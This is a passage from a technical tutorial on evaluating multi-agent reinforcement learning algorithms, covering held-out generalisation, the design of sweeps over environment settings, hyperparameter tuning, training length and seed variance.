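| PLR | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| ACCEL | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| PAIRED | 0.52 | 13.12 |
| The five test kitchens themselves | 204.44 | 216.76 |

The best held-out score was less than one soup per episode, or 6 per cent of what the same network scored after training on the test kitchens. Training on the test kitchens used only half as many steps, so neither the network's capacity nor the length of training explains the low held-out score. About a quarter of the random training kitchens were unsolvable, and many others required long, inefficient routes.

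Ruhdorfer and colleagues note that PLR had beaten other methods in earlier work on mazes, and argue that the ranking changed because a kitchen is harder to design. Randomly placed walls often still make a reasonable maze, but a kitchen needs its pots, plates and ingredients within reach of the right cook. This would explain why PAIRED's learned builder helps. But with the ordinary network, PAIRED scored lower than plain randomisation, so its advantage also depends on the cooks' network.

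The ranking also depends on the test kitchens. On another set, made by rotating, mirroring and squeezing simpler layouts, PAIRED averaged 19.9 and domain randomisation 13.1. But when these kitchens are grouped by size and shape, domain randomisation leads on the largest ones and on both squeezed groups.

PLR and ACCEL did worse than randomisation in both sets of kitchens. Both used MaxMC, the estimate that failed to find useful layouts in JaxNav. MaxMC may be even less informative here, because if the cooks have never delivered a soup in a kitchen, their best return so far is a poor guide to what better cooks could earn. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) also found that cooks did better when their training kitchens were chosen by return instead of regret. The tests paired them with a simulated human partner on five unseen layouts, and the comparison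 used only three seeds.

Test results depend heavily on how closely the training kitchens resemble the test kitchens. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) describes a generator that takes its walls from the five standard kitchens, places the objects at random and rotates the result, so testing these agents in the standard kitchens is closer to mixed training than to held-out testing. When Ruhdorfer and colleagues retrained the agents and tested them on 32 of the transformed kitchens, the average return was 0.46.

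### Comparing learning algorithms on new configurations

The studies of TABX, JaxNav and Overcooked each use one learning algorithm and compare ways of choosing its training configurations. They therefore do not show whether MAPPO generalises better than IPPO or QMIX, the comparison most users of a cooperative benchmark want.

The method of choosing configurations can confound that comparison. PLR, ACCEL and SFL adapt the configurations to how well the agents are doing, so MAPPO and IPPO would soon be training on different battles. If MAPPO then won more of the held-out battles, the cause could be the algorithm or the battles it had practised. Teoh and colleagues avoided this by using domain randomisation for every algorithm and setting the random seed so that all of them trained on the same sequence of environments. A researcher could do the same in TABX by training MAPPO and IPPO on one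 shared list of random configurations and testing both on the same new ones.

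## Designing a sweep over environment settings

A shared list of configurations lets MAPPO and IPPO train on the same battles, but the researcher still has to choose the configurations. A sweep trains or tests the same algorithms over a planned set of configurations, and the choice of set determines which claims the results can support.

### What "better when sight is narrow" means

"A is better than B when sight is narrow" could mean only that A wins more often than B at a narrow sight angle. One configuration is enough to test that. Usually, though, the researcher means that narrow sight is the reason for A's lead, in which case the lead should shrink when sight is wide. Testing this takes both angles, with everything else in θ unchanged. These win rates are invented:

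| | Wide sight | Narrow sight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| A's lead | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

A main effect is the effect of changing one factor, averaged over the values of the other factors. Choosing A instead of B has a main effect of 0.14. Narrowing sight has a main effect of −0.26, because it lowers the two algorithms' average win rate from 0.77 to 0.51.

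The interaction is again the change in A's lead, 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16. Comparing down the columns gives the same number, since narrow sight lowers A's result by 0.18 and B's by 0.34, and 0.34 − 0.18 = 0.16. Some statistics textbooks halve the result, so a paper should state its formula. The claim about narrow sight depends on the interaction, which the average lead of 0.14 does not show.

Interactions are harder to measure than average leads. If each of the four win rates in the table has an independent standard error of s, the average lead has a standard error of s and the interaction has a standard error of 2s. Measuring the interaction as precisely as the average lead therefore takes four times as many runs. A sweep with just enough seeds to rank two algorithms probably has too few to show that the ranking depends on sight.

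### Win rates and log-odds can disagree

The size of an interaction, and sometimes its direction, depends on the scale. The log-odds of a win rate w are ln(w/(1 − w)), which is 0 at a win rate of 0.50 and grows without limit as w approaches 1. In another invented example, the two scales give opposite answers:

| | A | B | Lead in win rate | Lead in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow sight | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
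| Wide sight | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 1.03 |

With wide sight, A loses 3 battles in 100 and B loses 8. With narrow sight, A loses 50 and B loses 60. A's lead in win rate is therefore twice as large with narrow sight (10 percentage points rather than 5), but its lead in log-odds is more than twice as large with wide sight. Choosing A over B prevents more than half of the defeats with wide sight but only a sixth with narrow sight.

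Both scales are valid. Someone who wants the most extra wins from a fixed number of battles should use the win rate, while someone who needs defeats to be rare may care more about the odds. The researcher should choose a scale before seeing the results, and should be cautious about an interaction that appears on only one. A reversal, where A has the higher win rate at one angle and the lower one at the other, is safer evidence because it also appears in the log-odds.

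### Floor and ceiling effects

Algorithms tie on SMAC's solved maps because they all win nearly every battle, which is a ceiling effect. They can also tie because they all win almost none, which is a floor effect. As a sweep moves from easy battles to hard ones, two algorithms may tie at first, separate at intermediate difficulty and tie again when the battles are too hard for both. The gap between them can therefore change because the battles get harder, regardless of which setting makes them harder.

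A single-agent experiment shows how much the range of a sweep matters. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) introduced bsuite, a collection of small tests that each target one ability. In its memory test, the agent sees a signal of −1 or +1 at the first step and must repeat it at the last of N steps. Only N varies, from 1 to 100.

DQN, a single-agent deep Q-learning method tested here without memory, learned nothing at any length above 1. A2C, an actor-critic method with a recurrent network, did well up to a length of 30 and was essentially random beyond it. A sweep over lengths of 5 and 20 would have shown a large, steady lead for A2C, while one over 40 and 100 would have shown no difference. A sweep has to include lengths on both sides of 30 to show that A2C's lead depends on length.

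The sharp drop also suggested its cause. Training passed the recurrent network's errors back through only 30 steps, so the limit came from this setting, not from recurrent networks in general. A single test at N = 50 would not have revealed the cause.

Averages over a sweep also depend on how the setting values are spaced. bsuite scores its memory test by the percentage of runs whose regret is below 75 per cent of a random policy's. An agent that succeeds up to length 30 and fails beyond it would score 30 per cent if tested on every length from 1 to 100, but 71 per cent (five out of seven) if tested on lengths 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. bsuite uses exponential spacing, as in the second case, which is reasonable but gives short memories more weight, much as a list of easy maps favours an algorithm that does well on them.

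### Matching difficulty

A researcher can avoid floors and ceilings by adjusting the enemy at each sight angle until a reference team wins about half its battles. In TABX, for example, the researcher could make the scripted units act at random more often when the agents' sight is narrow. Differences between algorithms can then appear at every angle.

The adjustment changes the enemies' behavior as well as the agents' sight. If algorithm A's lead grows at narrow angles, A may be better at coping with limited sight or at exploiting erratic enemies. Lowering the enemies' health instead would also change the reward for each hit.

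If the researcher uses B as the reference team, B wins half its battles at every angle because it is playing itself, so any interaction between algorithm and angle can appear only in A's win rate. A reference team trained by a third algorithm avoids this, though it may have its own weaknesses at particular angles.

Training at several enemy strengths for every sight angle is more informative. The researcher can then compare angles at the same enemy strength to isolate the effect of sight. The researcher can also compare configurations with win rates near one half to avoid floor and ceiling effects. If A's lead grows as sight narrows in both comparisons, neither difficulty nor the adjustment to enemy strength is a likely explanation.

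### Why changing one setting at a time can miss the effect

The cheapest sweep starts from a baseline and changes each setting separately. Suppose the baseline has wide sight and open ground, and these are A's true leads over B:

| | Open ground | Bushes |
|---|---|---|
| Wide sight | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Narrow sight | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Narrowing sight adds 0.03 to the baseline lead and adding bushes adds 0.02. A researcher who tested each change only on its own would expect a lead of about 0.07 with both, but the true lead is 0.30. The sweep correctly measures the interaction between algorithm and sight on open ground, which is 0.03, but does not measure it among bushes, where it is 0.26.

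Ellis and colleagues found in SMACv2 that the effect of one setting depended on another. Hiding enemies from teammates mattered little until they also removed the list of permitted actions.

*MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) provides a simpler case, a single-agent testbed with independently adjustable settings, including noise, reward delay and the number of irrelevant features. In one task, the agent moves a point towards a target. In the basic version, an action of size a lasting t seconds moves the point a distance of a × t. An earlier version of the paper reports that the best range of action sizes was inversely related to the length of a time step.

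Suppose the agent learns best when its largest move per step is 0.25, and the baseline sets both the largest action and the time step to 1. Changing one setting at a time gives a best value of 0.25 for each. Using both values together gives a largest move of 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, a quarter of the ideal distance.

Most experiments by Rajan and colleagues vary one setting over a grid and leave the others at their defaults. This is a sensible way to find out which settings matter, but the measured effect sizes apply only near those defaults.

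### What a full design costs

A full factorial design trains every algorithm at every combination of setting values, so it can measure every interaction among the chosen values. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Four settings, such as sight angle, number of bushes, enemy health and team size, with three values each give 3⁴ = 81 configurations. Training four algorithms with ten seeds each then takes 81 × 4 × 10 = 3,240 runs.

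These are the costs on one graphics processor if all 81 configurations ran as fast as clover does in *TABX*:

| Algorithm | Minutes per run of 20 million steps | Hours for 810 runs |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 8 | 108 |
| IPPO | 5 | 68 |
| QMIX | 29 | 392 |
| IQL | 29 | 392 |
| All four | 71 | about 960 |

At 20 million steps per run, the sweep would take 40 days on a single processor. At 100 million, it would take about 4,800 hours, or 200 days. QMIX and IQL account for more than four-fifths of the time, so a study that only compares critics can leave them out, which cuts the 20-million-step sweep to about 176 hours.

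A narrower question needs much less compute. If the earlier comparison of MAPPO and IPPO at five sight angles adds bushes as a second factor and uses ten seeds, it takes 200 runs, or about 22 hours at 20 million steps per run.

Another way to save time is to test only two values per factor, which reduces the four-factor design to 16 configurations and 640 runs, or about 190 hours. But two values can't reveal a peak between them. Rajan and colleagues found that agents learned best at an intermediate time step, both in their small task and in more complex robot simulations. If they had tested only a very short step and a very long one, they might have seen similar scores and concluded that the time step doesn't matter.

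The small tasks used by Rajan and colleagues need far less compute than TABX. One DQN run of 20,000 steps took 35 seconds on one core of a laptop, so 100 seeds at each of five reward delays took about five hours. The same number of MAPPO runs on clover would take 67 hours. Thorough designs are therefore practical on these tasks, but the tasks contain no teammates, and Rajan and colleagues place multi-agent learning outside their scope.

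There is some evidence that results from the small tasks carry over to larger ones. Rajan and colleagues ranked the setting values by an agent's performance, once on a small task and once on an Atari game, and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation was at least 0.7 in 27 of 36 comparisons. It averaged 0.87 for transition noise, 0.73 for reward noise and 0.62 for reward delay.

A high correlation here mostly means that more noise or delay hurts the same agent in both tasks. This is evidence about main effects, but an interaction could still fail to carry over. For example, noise can make two agents worse in both tasks while the gap between them widens in one task and narrows in the other.

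### Running only part of the design

A fractional factorial design runs a chosen subset of the combinations. To see what this gives up, take three factors with two values each, which makes eight combinations. Suppose A leads B by 0.25 whenever narrow sight and bushes occur together and by 0.05 otherwise, and enemy strength has no effect. A researcher runs these four:

| Sight | Ground | Enemy | A's lead |
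|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | Open | Strong | 0.05 |
| Narrow | Open | Weak | 0.05 |
| Wide | Bushes | Weak | 0.05 |
| Narrow | Bushes | Strong | 0.25 |

The subset is balanced, since each value appears twice and each pair of values from different factors appears once. A's lead comes from narrow sight and bushes together, but the subset tests that combination only with a strong enemy. A's average lead is therefore 0.15 against strong enemies and 0.05 against weak ones, and enemy strength appears to add 0.10. Statisticians call the effect of enemy strength and the joint effect of sight and bushes aliased. Running the other four combinations would separate them, but adding seeds would not, because every seed would repeat the same four.

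The larger design can be reduced from 81 configurations to a balanced third, or 27. With the same algorithms and seeds, this takes 1,080 runs and about 320 hours at 20 million steps.

Counting shows what the saving costs. To describe A's lead over B on all 81 configurations takes 81 numbers:

- 1 for the average lead.
- 8 for the separate effects of the four factors, two for each.
- 24 for the ways in which pairs of factors combine, four for each of the six pairs.
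- 48 for combinations of three or four factors.

Results from 27 configurations can determine at most 27 numbers. The average and the separate effects take up nine, leaving 18 for the 24 pair effects, even if combinations of three or four factors do nothing. The researcher has to assume that some pairs don't matter or accept that some pair effects can't be distinguished. The design is still reasonable for finding out which settings affect the lead, but it is poorly suited to a claim about a particular pair, such as sight and bushes, unless it keeps that pair separate from the others.

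A random design draws the configurations at random instead. It helps most with continuous settings, because 27 random draws can include 27 different sight angles, while the balanced third has only three. That makes a peak or a sudden drop easier to find. But in a small sample, narrow sight may happen to coincide with strong enemies, and the limit of 27 numbers still applies. This design trains a separate team on each configuration, whereas domain randomisation mixes configurations within one training run. All the algorithms should use the same draws.

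The researcher can also test more configurations with fewer seeds each. Osband and colleagues use 20 seeds for each basic test, and in the noisy-reward versions they run four seeds at each of five noise levels. Four runs give little information about any one level, but all 20 contribute to the trend. For the claim about narrow sight, a trend over many angles is often more useful than a precise win rate at two of them.

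### Settings that change something else

Even a full design can't separate the effects of two conditions that always change together. For example, TABX's difficulty tiers change two opponent settings at once. Conditions can also be linked through the reward or the length of an episode, which is harder to notice.

Rajan and colleagues ran into several and corrected for them:

| Setting they changed | What else changed | Correction |
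|---|---|---|
| Delay of d steps before each reward, in a 100-step task | the last d rewards never arrived | multiplied scores by 100/(100 − d) |
| The same delay in Atari games | rewards still owed at the end would be lost | paid them at the end of the episode |
| Number of correct steps, n, needed for a reward | the best possible score fell from 100 to 100/n | multiplied scores by n |
| Time step one-fifth as long, in a running-robot task | five rewards arrived in place of one | multiplied each reward by 0.2 |
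| Random noise in Atari rewards | the software turned every positive reward into 1, so a noisy reward of 0.01 became 1 | limited rewards to between −1 and 1 instead |

Multiplying each reward by 0.2 during training changes the signal the agent learns from, whereas multiplying a score after training only makes the results comparable on a graph.

The second stage matters more for comparing algorithms because they can respond differently to the same change in reward. When Rajan and colleagues replaced the Atari reward limit, scores on Breakout moved to a very different range for DQN and its successor Rainbow, but apparently not for A3C, an actor-critic method. A battlefield setting that changes the size of rewards could likewise change how QMIX compares with MAPPO without affecting how well either handles the battlefield.

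Episode length can change for reasons that have little to do with the intended ability. In the task of moving a point to a target, shrinking the target made episodes much longer because agents that had learned the task kept overshooting and circling it. Tougher enemies can also make battles longer. A budget of 20 million steps covers 100,000 battles of 200 steps but only 50,000 battles of 400 steps, so the agents see fewer endings. Discounting also makes the final reward count for less at the start of a longer battle.

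A researcher can check for this by recording episode length and average reward at every configuration. If tougher enemies lengthen the battles and A's lead grows, the researcher can compare the algorithms again after equal numbers of battles to test whether the number of training battles explains the larger lead.

Observation size can also change unnoticed during a sweep. Adding a teammate or a terrain zone normally makes each agent's observation longer, so the network has more inputs to process. In an experiment by Rajan and colleagues, adding irrelevant dimensions to a control task reduced performance even though the relevant part stayed the same. The extra dimensions also enlarged the set of actions, however, so observation size may not be the only cause. TABX's padding keeps the observation length fixed, but an added zone still replaces some zeros with numbers that the agents have to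 interpret.

The effect of changing a setting also depends on what the task already contains. Added reward delays hurt agents most on the Atari game Qbert and often had no visible effect on Breakout. Rajan and colleagues think this is because Breakout already has long delays between a good move and its reward. They base this partly on watching the games, so the explanation is plausible but not measured. Similarly, adding a bush may matter little in a TABX scenario where most enemies already start out of view. A researcher who varies the number of bushes should therefore also measure how often agents can see an enemy.

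### Choosing ranges and scenarios before the results

A researcher who tests five sight angles can compare ten pairs. Reporting only the pair with the largest change in A's lead would exaggerate the interaction, even if every number were correct. Extending a range until the expected pattern appears causes the same problem. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by fixing the angles, scale and main comparison in advance and reporting every configuration. The next section covers how to allow for many comparisons.

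Some trial runs are still necessary, because nobody knows beforehand where the floor and ceiling are. Rajan and colleagues first applied the reward noise from their small tasks to Atari, and the agents learned nothing. They then chose much smaller amounts "to show the trends". The new range was sensible, since a sweep in which every score was at the floor would have been useless. But a trend within that range is weaker evidence than if they had fixed the range beforehand, and the amounts of noise in the two kinds of task are not comparable. A cleaner procedure is to choose the range from trial runs, then discard those runs and start the main sweep with new seeds.

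A fixed analysis plan also helps. Each bsuite experiment specifies its environments, the number of episodes and how the score is calculated. Osband and colleagues also ask that every experiment target one issue, remove confounding factors, push agents beyond their normal range, vary in size and run in under 30 minutes. A TABX sweep could meet most of these conditions, although a QMIX run of 100 million steps on clover would take well over two hours.

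Rajan and colleagues object that bsuite's settings cannot be controlled individually, because its environments are already complex and specific tasks. The objection applies less to the memory test, which changes a single number, and more when a researcher compares scores from different bsuite environments and attributes the difference to one ability.

The choice of scenario can favour a method as much as the choice of range. bsuite's deep sea test is an N × N grid in which the agent descends one row per step. Each move right carries a small penalty, but moving right at every step earns a large reward at the end. An agent that moves at random finds that reward with probability 1/2ᴺ, about one in a thousand for N = 10 and one in a million for N = 20. Of the three methods tested, only Bootstrapped DQN performed well as the grid grew. Osband was first author on both the bsuite paper and the 2016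 paper on Bootstrapped DQN.

The result is still informative because the calculation shows why random exploration must fail, and anyone can check it. But the test can't establish how often real tasks have this structure. The same holds for clover and ribbon in TABX.

Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, recommends benchmarks developed independently of reinforcement learning to avoid this kind of experimenter bias. He prefers Atari games partly because professional designers made them for human players. Researchers still have to choose which games to use, though, and in his comparison of DQN and Rainbow, the ranking changed dramatically with that choice.

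A more practical safeguard for a sweep is to include configurations where the proposed explanation predicts no advantage, such as the full-sight setting suggested earlier for comparing MAPPO and IPPO. Researchers with no stake in either algorithm could also choose some of the configurations.

### What stays the same within one simulator

Every configuration in a TABX sweep has the same aiming rules, reward formula and kind of scripted enemy. Holding these constant makes the comparison easier to interpret, but it also means the sweep can't show whether its result depends on them.

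In the earlier comparison, *TABX* trained MAPPO and IPPO on three matched maps in TABX and SMAX. The results give an idea of how much environment settings can matter. Two of the maps were harder in TABX, and on the third, 5m_vs_6m, which environment is harder depends on when training stops.

The paper attributes the differences to TABX's movement and attack rules. On 2s3z, melee units must get close and land a hit before they receive any useful signal, whereas in SMAX getting close is enough. On 6h_vs_8z, agents must manage distance, direction and attack timing together. These explanations are plausible, but the simulators also use different enemy scripts, and the experiment did not change the rules one at a time. A more direct test would give TABX's agents SMAX-style targeting and keep the rest of the simulator the same.

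The important comparison for a claim about algorithms is whether MAPPO's lead over IPPO changes between simulators, but the paper discusses how hard the maps are and how quickly agents learn. Whether two simulators are equally difficult doesn't determine whether the same critic works better in both.

Software can also hold a condition constant without the researcher noticing. Castro gives the example of Atari games in which the player has several lives. By default, two popular libraries end the training episode when the agent loses a life, and two others continue until the game is over. DQN's results can differ greatly between these versions. A sweep in one library would keep its default throughout, and if the paper didn't mention the default, readers couldn't know that the result might depend on it.

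Treating the simulator as another factor would address this without repeating the whole sweep. If the first sweep finds that MAPPO's lead grows as sight narrows, the researcher can rebuild the widest and narrowest settings in a second simulator. Running MAPPO and IPPO with ten seeds at each setting takes 40 runs. If the lead grows there too, TABX's aiming rules are an unlikely cause. If it doesn't, the researcher should list TABX as one of the claim's conditions until someone identifies which rule is responsible.

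## Tuning, training length and statistics in a sweep

In a sweep, the win rate J(A, θ) depends on how the researcher tuned algorithm A and when training stopped, as well as on the simulator. The researcher also estimates it from only a few seeds. Tuning, training length and seed noise can each make A's lead over B change between configurations when the environment is not the cause.

### Tuning on one configuration or on each

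An algorithm's own numerical settings are its hyperparameters. They include the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, and the width of the network. In this invented example, each algorithm has two possible learning rates:

| | Wide sight | Narrow sight | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, low rate | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| A, high rate | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| B, low rate | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
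| B, high rate | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.65 |

A researcher who tunes both algorithms with wide sight picks the high rate for each. At that rate, A leads by 0.08 with wide sight but trails by 0.16 with narrow sight, so it looks unable to cope with narrow sight. If the researcher tunes separately at each sight angle, A leads by 0.08 with wide sight and 0.06 with narrow sight, and the interaction between algorithm and sight angle almost disappears.

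Separate tuning multiplies the compute needed for tuning by the number of configurations. Its results also don't show that A needs a different learning rate at each angle, which matters to anyone who can't retune for every new battlefield. A third option is to choose the single learning rate with the best average over both angles, which gives A 0.70 and B 0.65. The difference between the scores from separate and shared tuning measures how much an algorithm relies on retuning, and is 0.03 for A (0.73 − 0.70) and 0.01 for B (0.66 − 0.65).

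*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that several ways of normalising the advantages in policy updates improved performance but also made the algorithm more sensitive to its hyperparameters.

Choton, Woods and Hsu (2025), in *Efficient Environment Design for Multi-Robot Navigation via Continuous Control*, provide a real case of tuning on one configuration. They trained six algorithms on ten layouts in which robots have to visit a set of places. One controller steers all the robots, so the task is simpler than a Dec-POMDP. They ran 20 tuning trials per algorithm on the first layout and used the chosen hyperparameters on all ten. These are the average rewards over the ten layouts, in millions:

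| Algorithm | Default hyperparameters | Tuned on the first layout |
|---|---|---|
| CrossQ | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| TRPO | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| TQC | −0.20 | −0.86 |
| PPO | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| ARS | −0.27 | −1.53 |
| A2C | −0.52 | −0.24 |

Four of the six algorithms did worse after tuning. TQC was one of the two best in the tuning trials, but over all ten layouts it fell from third place to fifth. Choton and colleagues explain that the best learning rate for the first layout was too high for most of the others. They used only one seed, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

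In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) introduced ALEM, a cooperative survival game in which a single number controls how hard it is to coordinate. They tuned IPPO, MAPPO and an IPPO variant called HyperMARL at the Hard setting, but tuned PQN-VDN, a value-based method, at Easy. They did all the tuning on a smaller version of the game, with one level instead of nine. If PQN-VDN fell behind as coordination became harder, the cause could be the algorithm itself or its tuning at Easy.

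### How many tuning trials are enough

The 160,000-run study by Omi and colleagues has the most detailed evidence on tuning budgets. It covers offline reinforcement learning and imitation learning, in which a single agent learns from recorded data without exploring, so its numbers are only a rough guide for cooperative algorithms.

Omi and colleagues ran about 200 trials for most combinations of algorithm and dataset, then checked what smaller searches would have found. On continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. On Atari games, the ranking settled within 10 to 25 trials while the scores kept rising. Researchers therefore can't assume that the ranking is reliable once the scores have levelled off.

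They also found that scores varied more between hyperparameter choices than between seeds in 92 per cent of the 731 combinations they checked. Among the best quarter of hyperparameter choices, the two kinds of variation were about equal. Running more seeds therefore gives a more precise estimate for the chosen hyperparameters, but can't show whether they were a poor choice.

Most of the algorithms were sensitive to only one to three hyperparameters, but these often differed between datasets. For ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions, the learning rate usually mattered most, but sequence length mattered more on several datasets. Tuning only the learning rate across a sweep may therefore miss the hyperparameter that matters in some configurations.

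Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. With 25 trials for each of four algorithms on all 81 configurations, the earlier sweep would need 8,100 tuning runs on top of its 3,240 main runs. Tuning on only a few configurations spread across the grid would take fewer runs. The main sweep would then use the hyperparameters with the best average across those configurations, with new seeds.

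The number of trials can itself decide the winner. Suppose one in ten random hyperparameter choices gives A a win rate of 0.90 and the rest give 0.40, while B gets 0.70 with any choice. The expected best result for A after n trials is

0.40 + 0.50 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

A's expected best score is 0.45 after one trial, 0.68 after eight, 0.71 after nine and 0.86 after 25. B is therefore expected to score higher with up to eight trials, and A with nine or more. Plotting the expected best score against the number of trials, n, gives a budget curve, from which readers can see what to expect for their own budget.

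*Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) uses budget curves to compare single-agent methods. The variant SAC-λ-R led at every budget on the continuous tasks, so the amount of tuning does not explain its lead there. It also had the highest peak score on nine of the 14 tasks. But when methods were ranked by typical score over all the hyperparameter choices, SAC-λ-R fell to seventh on the MountainCar task.

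A sensitivity curve shows the score at each value of one hyperparameter. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains how to read one. If the curve is flat, the choice of value hardly matters. A large change in score within a narrow range means good values are hard to find. If the best score is at the end of the tested range, the true peak may lie outside it. In a sweep over sight angles, the researcher can draw a curve for each angle to check whether the peak moves.

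Comparing the sensitivity of two methods is difficult when they have different hyperparameters. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) notes that similar scores after tuning can conceal differences in sensitivity. It tests five hyperparameter choices with five seeds each and finds its own method more robust than a version of MAPPO that adds an exploration reward with a fixed weight. However, it varies an update rate in its own method and the reward weight in MAPPO. These have no common scale, so a wider range of reward weights could make MAPPO look more fragile.

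### What TABX reports about its training

*TABX* gives one set of hyperparameters for IPPO and MAPPO and another for IQL and QMIX:

| | IPPO and MAPPO | IQL and QMIX |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.004 | 0.00005 |
| Network width | 128 | 512 |
| Optimiser | Adam | RAdam |

The first learning rate is 80 times the second. Different methods often need different values, so this is not a mistake in itself. But *TABX* does not explain how the values were chosen or whether both families had the same tuning budget. A lead for MAPPO over QMIX on clover could therefore come from the learning method, the tuning or the size of the network.

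The comparison of IPPO with MAPPO is cleaner because they share every listed value, though those values could still suit one of them better, since MAPPO's critic has a different input. The choice of values is not obvious. The ALEM search, run on another game, included a learning rate of 0.004 for both algorithms but selected 0.0002 for each.

*TABX* also gives conflicting training lengths. One appendix lists 100 million steps for clover, bypass, ribbon and grid, and 50 million for the other four main scenarios, but then says that training on ribbon and grid was "extended" to 30 million steps, which would make it shorter. The appendix on running times gives 30 million for ribbon and grid and 20 million for the rest. Those times come from a different graphics card, so they may be from separate, shorter runs, but that would not explain the contradiction within the first appendix.

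The difference between 30 million and 100 million training steps matters most on ribbon, where MAPPO eventually won nearly every battle in the billion-step run. Readers can't place the main results on that learning curve without knowing which training length produced them.

### A novelty bonus that depends on another setting

Two more TABX scenarios, pingpong and encirclement, test exploration. In both, a stationary enemy shoots from a distance. Agents that approach it lose health, and so receive negative rewards, until one of them lands a hit. An agent that learns only from these early rewards will tend to stay away.

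*TABX* compares two ways to encourage exploration. The first is MAPPO's entropy coefficient, σ, which rewards the policy for keeping its actions random. The second is random network distillation (RND), which gives the agents a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states:

bonus = β × ‖f(s) − g(s)‖².

Here g is a network with fixed random weights, and f is a network that learns to predict g's output. The prediction error is large in a state unlike those the team has visited and shrinks as the team returns to it. The coefficient β scales the bonus.

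The experiment compared MAPPO plus RND with plain MAPPO at σ = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05. RND improved win rates in both scenarios. In pingpong, MAPPO plus RND reached meaningful win rates after 15 million steps. In encirclement, it learned faster at first but varied a lot between runs, and plain MAPPO with σ = 0.01 caught up after about 20 million steps.

How much the novelty bonus appears to help in encirclement therefore depends on the entropy setting of plain MAPPO, the comparison method. The benefit is small by the end of training if MAPPO uses 0.01, and apparently larger if it uses one of the other two values. The apparent benefit also depends on when training stops, because RND is ahead early on.

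Across a grid of values, average returns rose with a larger novelty bonus (β) and fell with a larger entropy coefficient (σ), especially in encirclement. So the value of σ that works well without the bonus may be too high with it. One possible reason is that random actions help agents find the first hit when nothing else encourages them to explore, but spoil their aim once the bonus has brought them close.

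In encirclement, agents can approach from the enemy's blind side, while in pingpong the enemy's position restricts their approach. To conclude from comparing the two scenarios that a novelty bonus matters more when there are fewer ways to approach, a researcher would need to tune σ separately for plain MAPPO and for MAPPO with RND, in both scenarios and with equal budgets.

### How the stopping point picks the winner

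Two learning curves can cross, so that one algorithm leads early and the other leads later. Suppose A learns quickly but levels off at a win rate of 0.60, while B learns slowly and levels off at 0.90. After t million steps with wide sight, their win rates are

A: 0.60 × (1 − e^(−t/5))

B: 0.90 × (1 − e^(−t/20)).

Now suppose that narrow sight makes both algorithms take twice as long to learn but does not change their final win rates.

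| Million steps | A, wide sight | B, wide sight | A, narrow sight | B, narrow sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

After 10 million steps, A is better at both sight angles, and after 100 million, B is. At 30 million, B leads by 0.10 with wide sight and A leads by 0.10 with narrow sight. The sight angle has changed only how long learning takes, but a researcher who stops at 30 million steps could mistake this result for strong evidence that A copes better with limited sight.

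Learning curves do cross in practice. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) tests a method for choosing training tasks that looks one, two or three steps ahead in a chain of tasks. When the target task was Dungeon, looking one step ahead gave the highest success rate early in training but levelled off below the other two settings.

Different parts of a score can also improve at different times. In ALEM, Tessera and colleagues trained HyperMARL on the Hard setting for three billion steps. The reward for ordinary achievements levelled off early, while the reward for coordination was still rising at the end. Stopping early would understate how well the agents could learn to coordinate. The study partly allows for this by selecting the best algorithm separately at 100 million steps and at one billion.

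Training every algorithm for the same number of steps does not always make a comparison fair. QMIX stores past battles and trains on them repeatedly, whereas MAPPO discards its data after a few updates. Gorsane and colleagues therefore recommend 2 million steps for methods that reuse data and 20 million for those that don't. They argue that the extra steps usually take little additional time on modern simulators. A study can also give each algorithm the same computing time, and in TABX MAPPO would then train for more steps than QMIX. Matching steps and matching computing time test different things, and the algorithms' ranking may depend on which is used.

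Castro asks researchers to state how the length of an experiment relates to its question. To compare final performance, researchers should train until the learning curves are flat in every configuration, and to compare learning speed, they should report how many training steps each algorithm needs to reach a chosen win rate. Publishing the full curves lets readers check both.

### Seeds and the spread between runs

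Even with good tuning and enough training, separate runs of the same algorithm can end with very different scores. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran two single-agent algorithms 100 times on each of 59 robot-control tasks. Only about 32 per cent of the sets of scores were consistent with a normal, bell-shaped distribution. Others were lopsided or had two peaks. On a task where the agent swings a pendulum upright, about 30 per cent of the PPO runs failed.

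Failures like these can look like an effect of the environment. Suppose 30 per cent of an algorithm's runs fail completely at every configuration and the rest win 90 per cent of their battles. With five seeds, about 17 per cent of the configurations will have no failed runs and average a 0.90 win rate. About 16 per cent will have three or more failures and average 0.36 or less. A researcher might look for a cause in the terrain or the enemy, even though the configurations are equally hard.

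Playing more test battles doesn't make up for a small number of training runs. If ten teams are trained from different seeds and each plays 32 battles, the sample size for judging the algorithm is ten rather than 320, because all of a team's battles depend on the same training run.

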